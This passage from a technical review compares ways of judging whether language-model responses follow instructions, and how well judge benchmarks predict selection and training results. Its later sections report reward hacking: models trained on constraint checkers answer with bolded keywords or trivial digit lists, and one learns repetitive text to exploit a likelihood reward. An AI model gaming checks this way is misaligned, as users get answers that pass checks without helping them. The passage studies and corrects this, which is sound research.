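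This is a large gain in detection, but the test suits the method because code can check eight of the ten constraint types and the researchers created the violations deliberately. Code could check far fewer items on a checklist of mostly tone and persona constraints. Reasoning models may also benefit less, since DeepSeek-R1 gained 7 points of F1 while GPT-4.1 gained 26. Each assessment needs several model calls, plus up to three attempts to repair code that doesn't run.

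#### Where it fails

The full system accepted 23 outputs that violated their instructions, each time because GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checker and the altered version satisfied the instruction. Ordinary software could avoid this by giving the checker the original file. The system also rejected 18 outputs that satisfied their instructions. Twelve of these rejections came from wrong verdicts on semantic constraints, and four came from code that failed, after which a language model gave the wrong verdict. The other two occurred because GPT-4.1 invented a constraint in one case and altered the text in the other.

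The system also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model was used as an ordinary judge. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions but put at least one in the wrong category in 508. For example, it treated topics as logical constraints and wrote code that searched for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education.

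Even a strong programmer can't write code to check every countable constraint. Wen and colleagues note that constraints that apply only to certain passages, such as a word limit on titles, are hard to check with code. One response may number the titles, another may put them in bold, and a third may add a comment on the same line. Code written for one layout would count the wrong words in another.

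NSVIF writes its code after seeing the response, so it can adapt to the layout, but the result depends on how the language model interprets that layout. Some passages, such as adjectives that express a feeling, have no reliable marker.

The formula also treats every constraint as mandatory, so no response can pass if two constraints conflict. To rank responses, a developer would need to use the separate verdicts instead of the overall pass or fail, and Su and colleagues don't test this.

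### IF-CRITIC, a judge trained on filtered verdicts

IF-CRITIC is a trained judge with 14 billion parameters that checks the whole list in one pass. It first appeared in November 2025, and its developers used code to correct the training data instead of running code for every assessment. They collected 55,000 instructions from real use and two responses to each, then built the judge as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote checklists, which the researchers used to train a smaller model to produce more. In a check of 1,000 samples, 97.5% of its checklists were correct.
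2. DeepSeek-R1 assessed each response five times, giving an explanation and a verdict for every constraint.
3. Two other language models checked these explanations and verdicts, and the researchers discarded the 11.3% that failed. For length constraints, a language model extracted the relevant passage, Python measured it, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its assessment.
4. A majority vote decided each verdict. The researchers dropped a constraint if less than 75% of the remaining assessments agreed.
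5. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to reproduce the results, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to correct its remaining mistakes.

For the DPO step, the new judge assessed each response ten times. An assessment with a wrong verdict became the rejected example. The chosen example was a copy in which the researchers replaced only the wrong parts with correct ones from the judge's other attempts. DPO with these edited pairs raised the average F1 from 0.82 without DPO to 0.87, while DPO with ordinary pairs lowered it slightly, to about 0.81.

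The data cost about $4,000 in API fees, and the researchers trained the model on eight H800 GPUs. They later used it to score responses for training, a task that took the larger QwQ-32B about 13 times as long.

#### What the training gained

On the four test sets in the one-pass comparison, Wen and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.866 for IF-CRITIC, against 0.857 for Gemini-3-Pro with its better procedure. IF-CRITIC also beat its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which scored at most 0.815. It could do so because it was trained on the teacher's verdicts after voting, checking and correction. Training on the unfiltered verdicts lowered the average to 0.79, and leaving out only the Python measurements lowered it to 0.82.

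IF-CRITIC's lead over Gemini-3-Pro depends on one test set, EvalCritic. The instructions in EvalCritic come from the researchers' own collection, though not from IF-CRITIC's training data, and IF-CRITIC's checklist generator wrote the checklists. On the other three sets, IF-CRITIC averages 0.865. Gemini-3-Pro also averages 0.865 when it judges the whole checklist at once, and 0.871 when it checks each item separately. Matching a leading model of late 2025 is still a good result for a model with only 14 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that IF-CRITIC detects violations better than Gemini-3-Pro.

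The evidence on ranking is weaker. Wen and colleagues tested pairs in which one response satisfied every constraint and the other didn't. IF-CRITIC chose correctly in 88% to 98% of them, compared with 57% to 71% for Skywork-Reward-V2. But the researchers removed every pair that IF-CRITIC tied. Since each pair has a correct winner, a tie means the judge missed the difference, so removing ties hides some of its mistakes. The original IF-RewardBench tests would have measured ranking better, but IF-CRITIC isn't among the 22 judges they included.

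### Classifiers on a small model's internal states

A small model may process the information needed for a correct verdict but fail to state that verdict. Xie and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Qwen3 models of four sizes. They gave each model an instruction, a response and one criterion, and recorded the numbers representing its internal state at the end of the prompt. A linear classifier, or probe, then turned these numbers into a probability that the response satisfied the criterion. They trained only the probe, not the language model.

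They compared this method with written verdicts and the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The table shows macro-F1 on science questions.

| Model | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

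The classifier nearly doubles the 1.7B model's score, but it was trained on labelled examples, while the model that wrote verdicts was not. When the researchers also trained the model to write verdicts, its score rose from 0.443 to 0.708, so the classifier's gain is smaller in this fairer comparison. On PointRubric, their benchmark of responses written to differ in quality, the trained 1.7B model's written verdicts were more accurate than the classifier's (90.2% against 87.5%, weighted by points).

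GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the scores measure how well the classifier imitates GPT-4o, including its mistakes. GPT-4o itself did little better than guessing on the Hard part of RubricEval. In a small check of PointRubric, people agreed with most of GPT-4o's labels, but those labels cover responses with differences that were added deliberately. The classifier might do much worse on responses where a model tried to comply and narrowly failed.

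Performance also falls on unfamiliar material. The 1.7B classifier scored 0.741 on a larger set that included responses from two other language models, and a version trained on science scored 0.718 on medical questions. Both are far better than the science scores for written verdicts without training. Still, a developer would probably need new labels for a new kind of task.

Those labels are cheap to collect, since GPT-4o labelled 3,766 criteria for about $2.43 in a related experiment. The classifier also needs few of them, and scored 0.805 with only 100 training questions. It took 31 seconds to judge one set of responses, while an 8B model that wrote its verdicts took 492 seconds.

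Xie and colleagues also added up the classifier's probabilities to score and rank whole responses. Among pairs that GPT-4o had not tied, the 1.7B model chose the same winner as GPT-4o in 92.4% of PointRubric pairs and 88.8% of science pairs.

#### Five scores from one pass

The probe judge still needs a separate pass for every criterion. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training five classifiers on the same internal states. The classifiers score accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and the average of their scores determines the ranking of the responses. Two newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, supplied the training scores for 10,000 pairs of responses.

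In November 2026, the 8B version scored 69.5% on RewardBench 2. Across four benchmarks, it ran about 21 times as fast as a judge that writes out its assessment. The method improves ranking but can't identify a particular violation. If a response to the museum request names the Louvre, the compliance score may fall, but the lower score doesn't show whether the response named the Louvre or had the wrong number of sentences. Compliance also makes up only a fifth of the final score, so a clear and thorough response could outrank one that follows the instruction better.

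### Comparing all responses and gathering evidence

Judges can also score all the responses together in one pass. In an April 2026 test of multimodal judges, which can assess material such as images as well as text, judges averaged 64.8 when they scored the responses together and 54.0 when they scored each one separately. The gain was in comparing responses, not in detecting violations, and is consistent with the results for separate ratings on DeepResearch RewardBench.

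Joint scoring replaces several calls with one but makes the input longer. GPT-4.1 had trouble with three long reports in one prompt, so the multimodal result may not hold for long responses with many constraints.

Skill-RM, which Chen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, has the judge gather evidence before it scores the responses. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on IF-RewardBench from 0.411 to 0.524, which would mean ordering 76% of pairs correctly instead of 71% if there were no ties. This gain of 0.113 is more than three times the largest gain GLM-4.6 got from voting without a checklist, but the judges are different, and a stronger model may make better use of extra work.

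The base model mattered even more. Without Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-27B already scored 0.282 higher than Qwen-3-32B. A method that helped a judge from 2025 may therefore add little to a newer one, so developers should measure its benefit again whenever they change the model.

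## Whether test scores predict results in selection and training

A better test score is useful only if the judge also selects better responses or trains a better model. Several benchmarks predict fairly well which judges will do best at selection. The evidence that benchmarks predict training results is weaker, and a trained model's answers can get worse even when a program checks every constraint.

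### Choosing the best of eight responses

In their March 2026 paper, Wen and colleagues tested selection on 300 new instructions from an online chat platform. One of their 16 models wrote eight responses to each instruction, and annotators made checklists and labelled the responses as they had for IF-RewardBench. Fifteen judges chose the best response in each set. Each judge's score was the average share of constraints that its chosen responses satisfied. When responses tied for first place, the researchers averaged their shares.

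| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.838 | 0.857 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.811 | 0.796 |

All the scores lie between 0.796 and 0.857. Wen and colleagues report no score for random choice, but it would probably be close to Llama-3.1-8B's 0.796, because that model's rankings on IF-RewardBench had a tau-b of 0.000 without a checklist.

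GPT-5-mini beats that figure by about 0.06. If the checklists are as long as those in IF-RewardBench, this amounts to one more satisfied constraint in every three responses. There is also no score for a perfect judge, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini achieved most of the possible improvement or only a small part.

#### Comparing benchmarks with Somers' D

Wen and colleagues used Somers' D to measure how well each benchmark predicted these results. It considers every pair of judges with different scores on the benchmark. Let $n_c$ be the number of pairs in which the judge with the higher benchmark score also selected better responses, and $n_d$ the number in which it selected worse ones. Let $t$ be the number of pairs in which the two judges did equally well at selection. Then

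$$D = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d + t}$$

Somers' D is 1 if the benchmark always ranks the better judge higher, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it always ranks the better judge lower. Ties in selection lower the score but ties on the benchmark don't, whereas tau-b treats both kinds of tie the same way.

The table gives the values calculated from the published scores, without a checklist. The last column leaves out the four best judges and covers the 11 that scored 0.826 or less in selection.

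| Benchmark | All 15 judges | 11 weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Peng and colleagues' IFBench | 0.58 | 0.49 |

IF-RewardBench orders 96 of the 105 pairs of judges the same way as the selection results. For the 12 general models using a checklist, its value is 0.76.

With so few judges, one unusual result can change these values noticeably. Without GLM-4.6, which selects well but does poorly on Peng and colleagues' IFBench, that benchmark's value would rise from 0.58 to 0.67. IF-RewardBench also has an advantage because it shares its annotation procedure, the 16 models that write responses and its method of comparing them with the selection study. The result is good evidence for developers with similar instructions, but IF-RewardBench's lead might be smaller on other material.

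### Why a checklist can make selection worse

All 12 general models had a higher tau-b with the checklist, but eight of them selected better responses without it. For example, the responses GLM-4.6 selected satisfied 81.7% of constraints with the checklist and 83.7% without it.

Ties for first place are a likely reason. In the museum example, the judge that misses the Louvre in response C ties C with A for first place. The true scores of these two responses average 0.83. A judge that compares pairs and ranks the responses A, D, C, B selects A, which satisfies every constraint. Yet the first judge has the higher tau-b, 0.87 against 0.50.

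Ties between flawed and flawless responses are probably common. GLM-4.6 found an estimated 43% of violations on IF-RewardBench. If a set had one flawless response and three with a single violation each, a judge with that detection rate would catch all three violations only 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, at least one flawed response would look as good as the flawless one.

Pairwise comparison rarely leaves a tie, so it can help even when the judge is only slightly better than chance at choosing between the top responses. It also uses 28 comparisons per set instead of eight assessments, which may explain part of the difference. A developer could combine the methods by scoring responses with the checklist and then comparing only those that tie for first place. Wen and colleagues don't test this combination.

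The checklist raised Llama-3.1-8B's selection score the most, from 0.796 to 0.811. The model's pairwise judgments had been no more accurate than random guessing, so dropping them lost little useful information.

### Best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models

In a larger and broader study from June 2025, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual questions, reasoning, chat and instruction following. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its choices.

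This is a strong result, but the reward models' scores varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The benchmark would be less useful for choosing between two good reward models.

The correlation was also lower for IFEval, the only one of the seven benchmarks that tests checkable constraints. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval results correlate less with the other tasks too, so the lower correlation may not be specific to RewardBench 2. Still, the 0.87 mostly reflects other abilities and can't be used as an estimate for constraint following.

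### Nine reward models in the same training job

Testing a reward model's usefulness for training takes far more compute than testing it for selection, because each reward model needs its own training run. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models in September 2024. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen example, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs.

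People compared the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The table shows the Arena scores, based on 12,190 votes, alongside each reward model's accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs.

| Reward model | Instruction-following pairs | Average of five subjects | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 62% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 57% | 62% | 1209 |
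| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 58% | 61% | 1189 |
| No further training | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 63% | 61% | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the model, but the gap between the best and worst results is modest. A 44-point lead means people would prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

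Accuracy on the instruction-following pairs correlated only weakly with the Arena scores, at about 0.2 (calculated from the table), compared with 0.6 for the average over all subjects. Nemotron-4-340B had the second-highest accuracy on instruction following but the lowest Arena score. However, nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true value of the 0.6 correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

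#### Which metrics worked best

The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. As with IF-RewardBench, this was the test most like the final measurement, which also used Chatbot Arena votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model, so one bad category may do a lot of damage.

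Among the metrics for correctness, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted results better than the simulated best-of-N scores. The area under the curve is the probability that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, after each prompt's scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1. It therefore depends on all 32 responses, not just the top one. Its better predictions give some support to tests that use more than the top response.

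Kendall and Spearman rank correlations, which measured how well a reward model ranked 20 language models by overall quality, had almost no relationship with the Arena scores. This finding doesn't apply to IF-RewardBench, which uses Kendall's tau-b to measure how well a reward model ranks responses to a single instruction.

Scores on the original RewardBench were even worse predictors. Among these nine reward models, which Frick and colleagues had picked partly for their high RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to produce worse models when used in training.

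### When the reward model and the trained model differ

Frick and colleagues used DPO to train on a fixed set of responses. Malik and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

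RewardBench 2 helped to identify very weak reward models, which gave worse results. Above that level, its scores no longer predicted results, and reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models about as good as the DPO version.

The main exceptions were reward models built on a different starting model. A reward model that began as Llama 3.1 Instruct often gave poor results when used to train Tulu, even if it scored among the best on RewardBench 2. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu share a base model and split text into the same units, so they differ only in their later training. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The drop remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for Tulu moving away from its starting point, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

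For reinforcement learning, the paper advises developers to repeat the top reward model's training recipe on their own model rather than download that reward model. A mismatch between the reward model and the developer's model harmed reinforcement learning but not best-of-N selection, where a high-scoring reward model could be used as it was.

### What accuracy can't predict

Even when the models match, two equally accurate reward models can give different results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated preferences in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. (This is not the Wen who led the work on IF-RewardBench.) They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which made 90 pairs.

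For each combination, the researchers measured what share of the possible improvement a model achieved when it followed the imperfect copy. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate copies generally led to better results, but results varied considerably among copies with similar accuracy.

A simple model shows what one would expect if the errors were random. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let $a$ be the reward model's accuracy on pairs, and $d$ the share of a gain in its score that reflects a real gain. The paper's equations then simplify to

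$$d = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

About 10% of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, 50% at 75% accuracy, and about 90% at 90% accuracy. By this formula, reward models with the same accuracy should give the same results.

The experimental results didn't follow the curve closely. As selection became more intense, the true score hardly fell with some copies but fell noticeably with others of similar accuracy, probably because some errors were systematic instead of random.

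#### More responses per prompt

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also suggests testing the judge on more responses to each prompt as a partial remedy. With five responses instead of two, and Kendall's tau as the metric, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.665 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.686 for PPO. These gains are small compared with the variation between samples.

For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, but ranking more responses takes more comparisons. When the number of annotator comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses still helped predict best-of-N results but gave no clear advantage for PPO. This supports the design of IF-RewardBench for selection more than for training.

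How well a test predicted results also depended on the quality of its responses. Pairs of a middling response and a poor one predicted best-of-N results best, while pairs of a very good response and a middling one predicted PPO results best. PPO changes a model more, so the reward model ends up scoring better responses. Most of IF-RewardBench's responses come from weaker models, so it may be less useful for predicting how a judge will perform late in training.

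### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy and tau-b both count every wrong ordering as an error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) argues that some errors make no difference in reinforcement learning and a few even help. In the simplest version of its theory, the push on a response during training is the response's current probability multiplied by its advantage, which here is its score minus the average score. Training can therefore push much harder on a common response of middling quality than on a rare excellent one.

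The table shows an invented case with the scores from one of their simulations. The middling response's true score is 0.8, but the faulty judge gives it −1.

| Response | Probability | Correct score | Push | Faulty score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Middling | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| All others | 79% | −1 | −0.300 | −1 | −0.016 |

With correct scores, training pushes the model towards the middling response about 17 times as strongly as towards the excellent one. The model soon writes the middling response nearly every time, and it can then take a very long time to switch to the excellent one. The faulty judge's scores lead it directly to the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

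They identify two kinds of harmless error. A wrong score usually does no damage if it is below the average, because training won't make that response more common. An error also matters little if the model almost never writes the response. In the museum example, a judge that reversed C and D but scored both below the average would get an arrow on the preference graph wrong, but this would have little effect on what the model learned.

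#### How far the argument goes

The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact calculations, so Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They trained four small models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores an error if all the worse responses score below the trained model's average.

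The adjusted accuracy, which ignores harmless errors, usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These correlations are lower than the 0.61 for PPO in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, where the reward models and the trained model all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Shang and colleagues used models from several families, so the kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found may explain some of the difference.

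A developer can't easily plan for helpful errors in a reward model, because whether an error helps depends on what the model being trained currently writes, which changes during training. For example, a low score for a middling response that might otherwise help would be harmful if the model had no realistic chance of finding a better response.

#### Credit for partial compliance

The theory does help in deciding whether to reward a response that satisfies only some constraints. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints. One reward gave half a point for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave one point only if the response satisfied both.

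When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, presumably because a model that never satisfies both constraints never receives any reward. The share of satisfied constraints, which IF-RewardBench uses as a response's score, is therefore not always the best reward, even when every verdict is correct.

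### Training with constraint rewards

One direct comparison suggests that better detection can improve training. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues used their classifier of a small model's internal states to provide rewards. Training with these rewards led to a score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the rewards came from the written verdicts of an 8B judge, which had detected violations less accurately. This is only one comparison, and other work shows that accurate detection isn't enough.

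#### Full marks for useless answers

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards from code that checks each constraint. Their main experiment used GRPO on an 8B Tulu 3 model already trained with DPO. The table shows the model's scores on IFEval, their own IFBench, and AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
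|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a preference reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

After training, the model was much better at satisfying constraints but much worse at answering the question. In one example, the user asks what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and adds requirements about length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model repeats the required keywords in bold and does no calculation.

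The code doesn't check whether the response answers the question. For the museum request, a program that counted sentences and checked that the word "Louvre" was absent would give full marks to "I'm tired. Ask someone else," and a judge of tone might pass it too.

To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on general preferences. A response that satisfied at least one constraint gained a point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but erased about three-quarters of the improvement on IFBench.

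#### The diagnosis behind CALIF

The problem extends beyond small research models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (October 2026) found that leading models with higher scores on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench tended to give worse answers. Three judge models gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the user also required exactly five numbers, the model replied with little more than the digits from 0 to 4. This reply satisfied the constraint, but the judges gave it 2.00.

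Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. The probability of a response, given both the request and the constraints, satisfies

$$\log p(y \mid x,c) = \log p(c \mid x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right concerns whether the response satisfies the constraints, and the second concerns how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. Code that checks constraints measures only the first term, so it can give a high score to a string of keywords that does terribly on the second.

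Adding the missing term directly to the reward doesn't work. When Yoon and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

#### A range instead of a maximum

Their method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The researchers then calculate how likely each answer is, per token, given the request alone. Call these average log-likelihoods $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies and $\ell$ is its own average log-likelihood, the reward is

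$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lower limit withholds the bonus from responses that fit the request less well than the model's earlier attempt. The upper limit removes the reward from suspiciously predictable text. Removing either limit lowered the quality of the responses. CALIF needs no judge during training because a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the likelihoods.

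The table shows averages over five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality.

| Training | IFBench | Response quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

In direct comparisons, CALIF had an adjusted win rate of 78.1% against the ordinary constraint reward. CALIF improved IFBench scores by less than half as much, but much of the extra improvement from the ordinary reward may have been worth little, because it came with a larger loss of quality. Among responses that failed their constraints before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the ordinary reward and by 0.28 with CALIF.

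The benefit extended to constraints that code can't check. On three benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the ordinary reward did so in 14. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point was less effective. A penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised Qwen3-1.7B's IFBench score only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF raised it to 28.78.

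Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gave the same bonus to responses it rated above its average. For the 8B Tulu model, this method scored higher than CALIF on answer quality (5.43 against 5.23) but lower on IFBench (26.89 against 29.78). The quality comparison favours the judge, because it had the same instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol, which rated the final answers.
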